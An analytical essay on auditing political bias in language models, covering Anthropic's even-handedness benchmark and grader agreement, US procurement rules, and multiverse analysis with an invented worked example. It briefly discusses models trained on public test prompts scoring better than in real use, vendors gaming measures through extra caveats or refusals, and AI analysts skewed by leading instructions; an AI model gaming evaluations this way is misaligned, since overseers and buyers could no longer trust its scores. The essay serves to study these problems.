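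Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. For even-handedness, it had three options: the first answer was better, the second was better, or both were similarly helpful. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair counted as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50%. The grader also rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how much it acknowledged opposing views, and used a similar scale for refusals. An answer counted if the combined probability of the top two ratings reached 50%.

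These were the results in November 2025, for models that their developers have since superseded:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less | 9% or less |
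| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic describes the top four models as similarly even-handed. That is reasonable, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about 80 uneven pairs and Gemini about 40.

The ranking changes with the measure. Gemini had the most even-handed pairs, but it was one of the two models that acknowledged opposing views least often. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure in the second column from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from behind Llama 4 to second place.

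A higher figure in that column isn't always better. The top rating of 5 is for an answer so hedged that it is hard to find a clear position in it. Someone who asked for a persuasive essay would probably consider that a failure. Claude Opus 4.1's 46% could therefore reflect fairness, a reluctance to do the task, or both.

An even-handedness score can also mislead by itself. A model that refused every request would treat both sides equally, and a grader could reasonably call each pair of refusals "similarly helpful". Readers need the refusal rate to rule this out.

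The 50% cut-off can also affect how models rank. If the grader assigns a 55% probability to "similarly helpful" for every pair from one model, that model scores 100%. If it assigns 99% to six out of ten pairs from a second model and 45% to the other four, the second model scores 60%, even though its average probability is higher (77% compared with 55%). Reporting the average next to the score would show whether a ranking depends on the cut-off.

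### A model can be even-handed and still lean

An even-handedness score, like the Washington Post's "both sides" label, doesn't show which side a model would take if asked for its view. Three of the models in the table, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, were also in Törnberg and Schimmel's forced-choice experiment. When the prompt gave no cue about who was asking, every model in that experiment was closer to Democrats on 70% to 77% of the most divisive questions. Claude and Llama were therefore at most seven points apart on that measure of lean, but 28 points apart on even-handedness. The simplest explanation is that the two studies measured different behaviours, though differences in how they set up the models might explain some of the gap. If so, Claude's 94% even-handedness score is no evidence that it lacked a lean.

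The even-handedness score also discards the direction of any lean. Llama 4 gave uneven answers in 34% of its pairs. Its score would be 66% whether the left-wing request got the better answer in all of those pairs, which would be a large lean, or in half of them, which would be no net lean. Anthropic's grader chooses which answer is better, so anyone who reruns the test could calculate the net lean by subtracting the share of pairs that favour the right from the share that favour the left.

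The models' instructions also differed. Anthropic tested its own models with the Claude.ai system prompt, which it had recently updated to include instructions for even-handed behaviour. It used other models' system prompts where they were publicly available, so Grok and Llama had their own, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results. Gemini scored highest without one, so a model doesn't need such instructions to score well. But the difference in instructions could explain some of the gap between GPT-5 and the higher-scoring models. A fairer comparison would test every model with and without the same neutral instructions.

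### When GPT-5 does the grading

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5's and Claude's grades for even-handedness differed most for Llama 4. When Anthropic's staff read the answers, they found two kinds of disagreement. In some pairs, one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without doing what the user had asked. In others, both answers were helpful but one was noticeably clearer or more persuasive. GPT-5 sometimes accepted both kinds of pair as even-handed when Claude did not.

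Llama 4's 66% would therefore probably have been higher with GPT-5 as the main grader. Claude's stricter grading seems right for the first kind of pair, since giving one side an essay and the other a remark that the issue is complex clearly treats them unequally. The second kind depends more on judgement, because no two essays are equally persuasive and someone has to decide how large a difference counts.

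Anthropic concludes that the results didn't depend strongly on the grader. Across the six tested models, scores given by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. Six models is a small sample, and Llama 4 is so far below the others on even-handedness that the 0.86 mostly reflects both graders putting it last. It is much weaker evidence that they would agree on the order of the other five.

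For individual pairs, the two graders gave the same even-handedness verdict 92% of the time. This sounds high, but most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by luck. Averaged over the six models, Claude marked about 90% of pairs as even-handed. If GPT-5 did the same and the two graders' labels were unrelated, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders cover:

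κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

Anthropic reports 0.55, which it calls moderate. Suppose each grader marks 10 of every 100 pairs as uneven, and they disagree about 8. They then agree on only 6 of the 10 pairs that Claude marked as uneven. Those pairs determine which models look biased, so the 92% agreement rate makes the graders look more reliable than they are.

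Anthropic compares the 92% with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise, and concludes that the models are more consistent than people. But graders that share a political lean can agree and still be wrong, so human ratings of slant remain a useful check.

The graders differed more on whether answers acknowledged opposing views. GPT-5 returned only labels, not probabilities, so Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 50% to 10%, where the two graders agreed most. GPT-5 evidently applied a much looser standard than Claude. By GPT-5's standard, the percentages in the table's second column would probably be higher, and the ranking could change too. Some of the agreement on this measure is also a result of adjusting the cut-off.

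OpenAI's test raises a more direct concern because GPT-5 thinking graded its own and its predecessors' answers, and the GPT-5 models scored best. OpenAI checked the grader against its reference answers, which is useful, but those answers reflect OpenAI's idea of objectivity. Having another company's model grade the answers too would show whether the 30% improvement depends on the grader.

### When the developer chooses the test

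A developer has an interest in a test that its own products pass. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". Both companies also train their models towards the behaviour they measure. OpenAI based its grading on the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic says it uses even-handedness as the standard for both training and testing.

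It makes sense for a developer to test a model for the same kind of fairness it was trained for, but a different reasonable standard could produce a different result, and the developer has no incentive to look for one. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or way of measuring it. A developer could also try several tests and publish only the most favorable result. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did so, but readers can rule it out only if the developer preregisters the test.

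The usual reply is that publishing the prompts and code lets outsiders check the work. This is a good reply for Anthropic, which released all its prompt pairs and the grader's instructions. Anyone can run the test with another grader or cut-off, or count which side the uneven pairs favour. Two competitors also scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models on the main measure, which counts in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's post shows only ten sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, which isn't enough to reproduce its scores.

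But publishing the code can't fix a poor choice of question. Someone who reruns Anthropic's test will get another estimate of even-handedness but won't learn which positions the models take. Public prompts can also end up in later models' training data, by accident or on purpose, and those models may then do better on the test than in real conversations.

### The executive order and the budget office's guidance

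On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that limits which language models federal agencies may buy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means giving truthful answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

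An audit can't fully determine whether a company has complied with the rule for developers, because audits measure what a model writes and the rule is about what developers intended. A model could lean left because of its training text, even if no one at the company wanted it to. It is unclear whether such a model would still count as a "neutral" tool. The order also directs the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

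The Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance on December 11, 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from vendors:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources that help people use the product properly
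- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these has to include a test of political lean. An agency that wants more may ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias evaluations, and Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. Anthropic had published a similar method four weeks earlier, but the guidance doesn't require that method or any other test, and it sets no pass mark. It instructs agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

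### How agencies have applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is much more specific about testing. Since May 2026, its standard contract clause has required vendors to run documented bias evaluations, including "prompt-pair" and ambiguity tests where feasible, on government-defined test suites. Vendors must recheck their compliance every year. If a vendor fails to correct a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or pursue termination.

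The department also changed the standard vendors must meet. Under its clause, a model must not by default "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This standard applies to the model's behaviour, whatever the developer intended, so an audit could in principle detect a violation. But "any viewpoint", taken literally, would include support for wars of conquest, one of the fringe positions in the questions that the Washington Post used. The standard could also conflict with truth-seeking whenever the facts count against a viewpoint.

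The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has revised its rules repeatedly. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose them, and made the contractor liable for the cost of removing a noncompliant model. After industry objected, the GSA issued a second draft in June. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the contractor would now get written notice, a chance to fix the problem and enough information to understand the government's finding.

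Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups asked the GSA to remove the neutrality requirement. They argued that if the principles are not clearly defined and the government picks the benchmark, officials have wide discretion over which models pass, which an administration could use to push developers towards its own politics.

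The GSA released the final wording of its clause at the end of September 2026, and the clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. If it ends an order for cause, the contractor is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value.

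Will (2026) notes in a second article, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the government can still request a contractor's testing methods related to the principles. In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The wording may change again, because a formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

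The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that parts of the military can adapt the contract templates to the purchase and its level of risk. A company selling the same model to the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and a GSA customer could therefore have to give each one different evidence of neutrality.

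### If a contract depends on the score

Suppose an agency had used Anthropic's November 2025 figures to decide which models to buy. If it had required 90% even-handed pairs, GPT-5 would have failed by one point, though it might have passed with a different grader or system prompt. If it had instead required a third of answers to acknowledge opposing views, Gemini would have failed despite having the highest share of even-handed pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have met that requirement with its corrected score of 35% but not with the 28% Anthropic first published. A 4% limit on refusals would have excluded Claude Opus 4.1.

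A forced-choice test of lean could have excluded all of them, since every model in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment leaned left. None of these requirements would be absurd, so an official who could choose among them after seeing the scores could exclude a disfavoured company without falsifying anything. This is the forking-paths problem with money at stake, and it's a good reason to fix the test and the pass mark before any vendor submits a model.

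Vendors would also adapt to whichever measure the agency chose. A requirement to acknowledge opposing views rewards adding caveats, even to answers that don't need them, and a test that ignores refusals rewards declining to answer. A forced-choice test might lead developers to train their models to pick moderate options on questionnaires, with little effect on the essays and summaries that government staff request.

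The government could make this harder by keeping its questions secret, as the GSA's first draft allowed. But a contractor that fails a secret test can't check whether the questions were loaded or the grader was unreliable. One compromise is to publish the scoring rules, the grader's instructions and a sample of the questions, keep the remaining questions private until the contract decision, and then release them with the model's answers. The agency would have to pay for new questions for the next round, but a contractor could use the released material to contest a bad result.

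## Multiverse analysis of a political audit

In a multiverse analysis, an auditor runs every reasonable version of a test and publishes all the results, which leaves less room to pick the version that gives a convenient result.

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method. Its premise is that researchers partly construct their data, because they must decide whom to exclude, where to split a scale and which items to combine before raw answers become a data set. If several decisions are reasonable, the same raw answers produce several data sets, which may give different results. A multiverse analysis repeats the same statistical test on every one of these data sets.

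### One study, 120 data sets

Steegen et al.'s example is a paper by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013), which reported that the menstrual cycle affects women's religiosity and politics, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. Steegen et al. found five arbitrary decisions in the original data preparation. For instance, the researchers could have defined the fertile days in five ways, and could have counted a woman who was "dating or involved with only one partner" as single, counted her as in a relationship, or left her out. Where possible, Steegen et al. took the alternatives from other papers by Durante, which made them hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

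This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations for the first study. Sixty were inconsistent, such as those that used a woman's reported cycle length for one step and her computed cycle length for another. Dropping them left 120. The second study had 210.

| Outcome | Original p-value | Combinations with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 42% |
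| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

If the cycle had no effect, about 5% of combinations would be significant on average, so the first result is no better than chance. The four results near 50% are more interesting because a reader can look for the decisions that separate the significant half from the rest. For social attitudes, the difference depended mostly on how the "dating" women were classified. The effect was almost always significant when they counted as single and disappeared when they counted as being in a relationship.

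A clearer question about relationships would have removed the ambiguity and cut the 120 combinations to 40. Steegen et al. call this deflating the multiverse, and they consider it the proper response to a fragile result. Preregistering one of the 120 combinations would not have been a substitute, because nobody would have seen the other 119.

### The specification curve

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents a method closely related to multiverse analysis. It includes only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. For example, a researcher who has already transformed a variable with log(*x* + 1) gains nothing by adding log(*x* + 1.1).

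Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification curve analysis to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Four published critiques had each proposed a different analysis in which the effect vanished. Simonsohn and colleagues listed the reasonable options for five decisions, including which storms to exclude and how to measure a name's femininity, which produced 1,728 specifications.

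A specification curve has two panels. The upper panel shows the estimates from lowest to highest. The lower panel uses a column of dots to mark the choices behind each estimate. If the dots for one choice cluster at one end, that choice pushes the result in that direction. The hurricane estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a feminine name. Most were positive, but only 37 of the 1,728 were statistically significant, so readers could see that the finding was weak without deciding which of the four critics was right.

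The last step tests the whole curve. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which guarantees that names have no effect, and estimate all 1,728 specifications again. They repeat this many times to see what curves look like without an effect, then check whether the real curve is unusual. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings and judges one robust, one weak and one not robust at all.

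### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to compare the lean of two chatbots, A and B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first defines the quantity to be measured as the average lean of the written answers that an anonymous user gets to English questions about US policy, with refusals counted as neutral. This definition settles the language, the cue about who is asking, and the treatment of refusals, and without it the auditor would have no principled way to exclude any alternatives.

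The auditor next lists the choices that remain open. There are three wordings of the request, two sets of 60 questions on the same subjects, two AI graders and two answer formats, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Half of them use forced choice and must be excluded, because a ticked box is not a written answer. Forced-choice answers also need no grader, so those 12 combinations were really 6, each counted twice. Excluding them leaves 12 specifications.

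Running all the specifications takes fewer model calls than it seems, because both graders can score the same texts and only the wordings and questions require new answers. With ten answers to each question, the total is 3 wordings × 120 questions × 10 answers × 2 models = 7,200 calls. If there are too many specifications to run, Simonsohn and colleagues recommend a random sample of a few thousand. The PCT audit with 300 configurations also used a sample, because running every combination wasn't feasible.

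The score is the percentage of right-leaning answers minus the percentage of left-leaning ones, so negative numbers are left of the midpoint. The table lists the results in the order of Model A's scores, as a specification curve would:

| Wording | Question set | Grader | Model A | Model B | Further left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | X | −31 | −12 | A |
| 1 | 1 | X | −27 | −10 | A |
| 2 | 2 | X | −25 | −24 | A |
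| 2 | 1 | Y | −23 | −4 | A |
| 3 | 1 | X | −22 | −7 | A |
| 1 | 2 | X | −21 | −22 | B |
| 1 | 1 | Y | −19 | −2 | A |
| 2 | 2 | Y | −17 | −16 | A |
| 3 | 2 | X | −16 | −19 | B |
| 3 | 1 | Y | −14 | +1 | A |
| 1 | 2 | Y | −13 | −14 | B |
| 3 | 2 | Y | −8 | −11 | B |

A summary needs at least these figures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −20 | −11.5 |
| Range | −31 to −8 | −24 to +1 |
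| Left of the midpoint | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Further left than the other model | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The auditor can say that Model A leans left under every specification and that Model B nearly always does. How the two compare depends on the question set. On set 1, A is further left by 15 to 19 points. On set 2, the models are never more than 3 points apart, and the order changes with the wording. Reporting only that A is further left in 8 of 12 specifications would hide this difference and suggest a moderately reliable order. The next step is to find out what distinguishes the two sets. If set 1 contains several loaded questions, rewriting them would deflate the multiverse.

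The share of specifications that put Model B on the left, 11 of 12, depends on how many versions of each choice the auditor included, so it is not a 92% probability that B leans left. Only one specification puts B on the right, and it uses wording 3. Adding four near-copies of that wording would raise the share on the right from 1 in 12 (8%) to about 5 in 28 (18%) without revealing anything new about the model.

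The plot should also show the sampling error of each score in the table. To compare the models, the auditor can adapt the shuffling test. For each question, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' answers, and applies the same swap in every specification that includes the question. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a median gap would arise if the models were interchangeable. To test whether a single model leans at all, the auditor can resample the questions instead, much like the bootstrap that Simonsohn and colleagues suggest for data without random assignment.

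### 960 analyses of German politicians

In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out multiverse analyses of three published studies in computational social science. One of the studies, by Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), is a good model for political auditors because, like a political audit, it depends on software that classifies political text. Birkenmaier and Lechner used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to detect two personality traits in sentences by German politicians. They found that politicians from left-leaning parties expressed more communion (roughly, warmth and concern for others).

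Linde and colleagues varied the classifier, its settings and training examples, the sample of sentences and the final statistical model. The available settings depend on the classifier, so the total of 960 combinations is the sum of 672 for trained classifiers and 288 for prompted language models. Most estimates were in the same direction as the original. But when the researchers drew an equal number of sentences from each party, most of the intervals included zero. This may be because that sample had only 2,100 sentences, compared with 15,000 in the original.

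Linde and colleagues made two reporting choices worth copying. They plotted the results of the two statistical models separately, because the models estimate different quantities, and they reported what failed. One trained classifier failed completely in 36 cases, and a language model called Teuken left more than half of the sentences unclassified. The failures weren't spread evenly across parties, which could create a false link between party and personality. Political audits have the same problem when a grader can't classify some answers, or a model declines some questions, more often on one side than on the other. Dropping those cases without reporting them hides a possible source of the lean.

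The 960 combinations do not include the original analysis. Linde and colleagues didn't rerun DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o, which the original researchers had also tried, because they considered results from models hosted by someone else irreproducible. They used models they could run themselves. Auditors of commercial chatbots can't do that, since the hosted model is what they are studying. They have to run the whole multiverse within a short period and keep every answer.

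Another of the three analyses tested two claims from the same study of friendships in American classrooms. The claim that helpful children have more friends held up in 319 of 324 specifications. The claim that children befriend others who are about as helpful as themselves held up in only 47. Of those 47, 41 measured similarity by the absolute difference between two children's scores and 6 by the squared difference. Similarly, a political audit's finding that models lean left could hold up in most specifications, while its finding about which model leans furthest holds up in few.

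### How the model can explain 96% of the variance or 4%

Auditors who run many specifications often want to know which choice matters most. A common answer is eta squared (η²), the share of the total variance in the scores that goes with one factor:

η² = variance between the averages for that factor / total variance

Two audits used this measure and reached opposite results. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) attributed more than 90% of the variance to the model and almost none to the wording of the prompt. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) attributed 88% to 93% to the prompt and less than 3% to the model.

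Sakhawat and colleagues gave the PCT and two similar quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values, to 26 models. Each model took each quiz ten times with the same prompt. To test the effect of wording, they had seven models answer once under each of the ten opening phrases from the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, without changing the questions. The model accounted for over 90% of the variance on nearly every axis, with a low of 73% on the SapplyValues authority axis. The opening phrase never accounted for more than about 2%.

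Bućan and colleagues gave seven models the 70 questions of 8Values with no persona and with 12 political personas, each described in 70 to 250 words. The personas ranged from moderate to extreme in the economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian directions. With ten repetitions, this produced 63,700 answers. The persona explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis, while the model explained 2.5% and 0.7%.

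A small calculation shows how both can be right. Model A has an average score of −3 and Model B an average of −1, so each is 1 point from their joint average. Changing the wording moves both models by 0.2 points in either direction, and assigning a persona moves both by 5 points:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First wording | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Second wording | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| Left-wing persona | −8 | −6 |
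| Right-wing persona | +2 | +4 |

Model effects of ±1 have a variance of 1² = 1. Wording effects of ±0.2 have a variance of 0.04, and persona effects of ±5 have a variance of 25. So the model's share is

- with the two wordings: 1 / (1 + 0.04) = 96%
- with the two personas: 1 / (1 + 25) = 4%

The models are 2 points apart in every row. Only the other term in the denominator changes, and the auditor sets its size by choosing the prompts. An auditor can make the model look important by varying synonyms, or unimportant by adding Marxist and fascist personas.

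Bućan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that the high share for personas is "partly by construction", and they attribute the conflict with Sakhawat and colleagues to what each study held fixed. But they argue that the low share for models is a real discovery because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it, which is doubtful. Suppose that six models swing from 10 to 90 on a 100-point scale as the persona changes, and that a seventh stays at 60 whatever the prompt. The models' averages are close together (50 for the six and 60 for the seventh), so the share for models is less than 1%. The seventh model's resistance mostly affects the interaction, the part of the variance that arises because models respond differently to the same persona, which would be 14%. In the actual data, the interaction was 8% on the economic axis and 5% on the society axis. Bućan and colleagues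 rightly draw attention to it, and it is better evidence about resistance than the share for models.

They also say that a model's default position captures under 3% of the variance that matters in interactive use. This would follow if the instructions people give chatbots varied as much as the 12 personas. But few users write a 200-word statement of hardline authoritarian views before asking a question, and in the Princeton study of real ChatGPT accounts, memory shifted answers by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

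In Sakhawat and colleagues' wording test, six of the seven models had average economic scores between −2.5 and −6.3 on the PCT, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0. Without Grok, the variance between models falls by about four-fifths, from 8.4 to 1.5. But the share of total variance attributed to the model, recomputed from the published averages, falls only from 99% to 97%, because wording had so little effect. The high share therefore doesn't depend on Grok, but it is also a poor measure of how far apart the models are.

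The ten phrases may also be too similar to show how much the choice of prompt matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested in both halves of the study. It averaged −5.3 on the economic axis with no opening phrase and −6.3 across the ten phrases. That 1-point gap is more than four times the standard deviation among the phrases (0.2). It could come from including any phrase at all or from a change in the model between the tests. Röttger and colleagues had moved GPT-3.5 by 1.7 points with two of the same phrases. Sakhawat and colleagues used newer models and surrounded the phrase with a long fixed instruction that described the task as an academic survey, which probably weakened the phrase's effect.

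Effects in points are easier to compare than shares. Both teams used 8Values, where each axis runs from 0 to 100. The average economic scores of the 26 models spanned 28 points, from 48 to 76. The most extreme economic-right persona moved the seven models by 52 points on average, counting movement on both the economic and society axes. A politically neutral persona of the same length moved DeepSeek, the one model that Bućan and colleagues tested with it, by only 4 points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that differences between models and the effect of an extreme persona are both large, which is not apparent from the "under 3%" figure.

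Even in points, the result depends on whether we measure how far the models moved or where they ended up. The most extreme economic-left persona moved them 38 points, less than its right-wing counterpart did, which makes them look more willing to go right than left. But they ended up closer to the left-wing extreme (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points away). The two measures disagree because the models started on the left, which may also explain much of the lopsided response to conservative askers.

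### Specifications that don't belong together

Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that multiverse analysis misleads when researchers treat unequal options as interchangeable, and their objection applies to these two audits. A multiverse that combined ten synonyms with 12 personas would give a wide range of scores and attribute a tiny share of the variation to wording, but neither figure would measure anything useful. They recommend pooling only equivalent options, dropping any that are clearly worse, and analysing the rest separately.

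The invented audit shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that the auditor had kept the forced-choice specifications, and that they gave these scores:

| Wording | Question set | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −48 | −50 |
| 2 | 1 | −55 | −57 |
| 3 | 1 | −41 | −46 |
| 1 | 2 | −44 | −60 |
| 2 | 2 | −50 | −66 |
| 3 | 2 | −38 | −55 |

Pooling all 24 original combinations, with each forced-choice score counted twice, would give Model A a median of −34.5. That falls in a gap between its written answers, which all score −31 or higher, and its forced choices, which all score −38 or lower. Model B's median would be −35, so the two models would look almost identical. Pooling would hide the most interesting result in the data, which is that A is usually further left in written answers and B is always further left in forced choice.

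A multiverse can also be too large. Linde and colleagues describe an exchange over a political science paper that ran 3.6 billion specifications. Its critic, Auspurg, objected that most of these were inferior, obscured the good models, and exaggerated how uncertain the findings were. A large multiverse can also make a finding look too certain. A researcher could drop one unremarkable observation at a time from a huge data set, get a million nearly identical results, and call the finding robust.

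Defenders of the method reply that the procedure Simonsohn and colleagues proposed excludes any analysis the researcher considers invalid. When two researchers disagree about what is valid, each can publish a curve, and readers can then tell whether the conflict comes from different views about valid methods or from selective reporting. Steegen et al. are more permissive. They would include every plausible option, not only the best one, and let readers give more weight to the rows they trust. This works for a table of 12 rows but is much less convincing for thousands, where most readers will look only at the median.

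Linde and colleagues adopt Del Giudice and Gangestad's categories but show how hard they are to apply. DeepSeek-V3 was the best classifier by the usual standard, accuracy on human-labelled sentences, so a strict reading would have required them to drop the rest. They kept the others as equivalent because a classifier can be slightly more accurate overall and still make errors that favour one party, which accuracy doesn't measure. They admit that others could object, and suggest that independent experts review the list of specifications and reject the bad ones before anyone runs them.

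The objection applies most strongly to summaries that pool everything. It applies less to the display itself, which lets readers separate the groups again. An auditor can answer most of the objection by first stating which quantity the audit is meant to estimate, plotting a separate curve for each quantity, and justifying every option in a sentence. People will still disagree about uncertain cases such as language, but showing each language's curve next to the pooled one requires nothing extra.

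### AI analysts that write the list

Multiverse analyses have been rare partly because they take a lot of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had AI agents run them for ten published papers in management and economics. One agent listed the possible options, between 138 and 266 per paper. A separate agent judged which were valid before any results existed. Others ran the remaining specifications and checked the code. The agents produced 1,755 estimates at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper, with a median of about three hours of agent time.

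Across papers, the share of valid specifications that agreed with the published direction ranged from 22% to 100%. Fewer specifications both agreed and were statistically significant, and for two papers none did. Gao and Xiao chose some of the papers deliberately, so these figures don't describe the whole literature. They warn that a result that depends on the specification doesn't prove a paper is bad, since researchers may disagree about whether an alternative specification is a fair test.

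This approach would suit a political audit. An agent could write paraphrases, check which combinations are inconsistent, and rescore the stored answers under every scoring rule. The audit would cost more than Gao and Xiao's study, which only reanalysed existing data, because new prompts require new answers from the audited models.

Their pilot study suggests that one agent's list of options would be incomplete. They gave 150 agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed for reasons already seen among human researchers. For example, trading volume grew by 6.1% a year when agents measured it in dollars but shrank by 4.6% when they counted shares. But all 150 estimated the trend with the same kind of regression, while 58% of human teams in an earlier study had used a different approach. The instructions may have encouraged the agents to choose the same method. Models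 from the same company also differed. On one hypothesis, every agent running Claude Opus chose one measure of market efficiency, while 87% of those running Claude Sonnet chose another. An auditor should therefore collect options from several companies' models and from people, particularly when one of those companies made the chatbot under test.

Asking the agents to agree on the best method didn't help. Written reviews by other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those that settled on the same measures, but mostly because they imitated the reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. If AI analysts agree on a specification in an audit, they may have copied it rather than independently found it to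 be the right one.

Automating analysis also makes selective reporting easier. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran 4,946 automated analyses of three data sets with four language models. An AI auditor rejected a third of them as invalid. The researchers also varied the analysts' instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for supporting results. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging instructions than with the most skeptical ones, depending on the data set. The instructions still shifted the results among the analyses that passed the audit, so screening for validity doesn't remove this effect.

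A company that wants to show its chatbot is neutral, or a campaigner who wants to show it is biased, could generate hundreds of defensible audits this way and publish the 20 most convenient as a multiverse, and each would survive inspection. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish the prompts they gave their AI analysts along with the data and code. For a political audit, that record should also include the options the agents proposed and the auditor rejected, with the reasons, because the auditor could have rejected options to get a convenient result.

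## Preregistration and reporting rules

Selective reporting goes unnoticed because nobody outside an audit knows what the auditor planned. With preregistration, the auditor posts a dated plan on a public register before collecting the data. If the plan names one prompt, one set of questions and one scoring rule, the auditor can't replace them after seeing which way the model leans without readers being able to tell.

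*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which measures how well language models check work they didn't produce, registered all but two of its studies before the first model call. The plans fixed the hypotheses, main outcome, method for calculating intervals, budget and stopping rule. When the researchers planned to depart from them, they filed a numbered amendment that recorded what they knew at the time. A political audit would also have to fix the exact prompts, model versions, grader and treatment of refusals.

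Preregistration works well for surveys of people because the answers don't exist until someone asks the questions, but an auditor can query a released chatbot before registering. The auditor can try 50 prompts on Monday, register the one that gives the strongest lean on Tuesday, and run the official test on Wednesday. The registration would still come before the official test, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the auditor from choosing a prompt for its result.

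A timestamp can't rule out that the decision rules were written after someone had already learned from the model. For one experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the rules went into the project's repository 18 seconds before the run started. The log is proof that the run used those rules unchanged, but it doesn't record what anyone had learned from the model beforehand.

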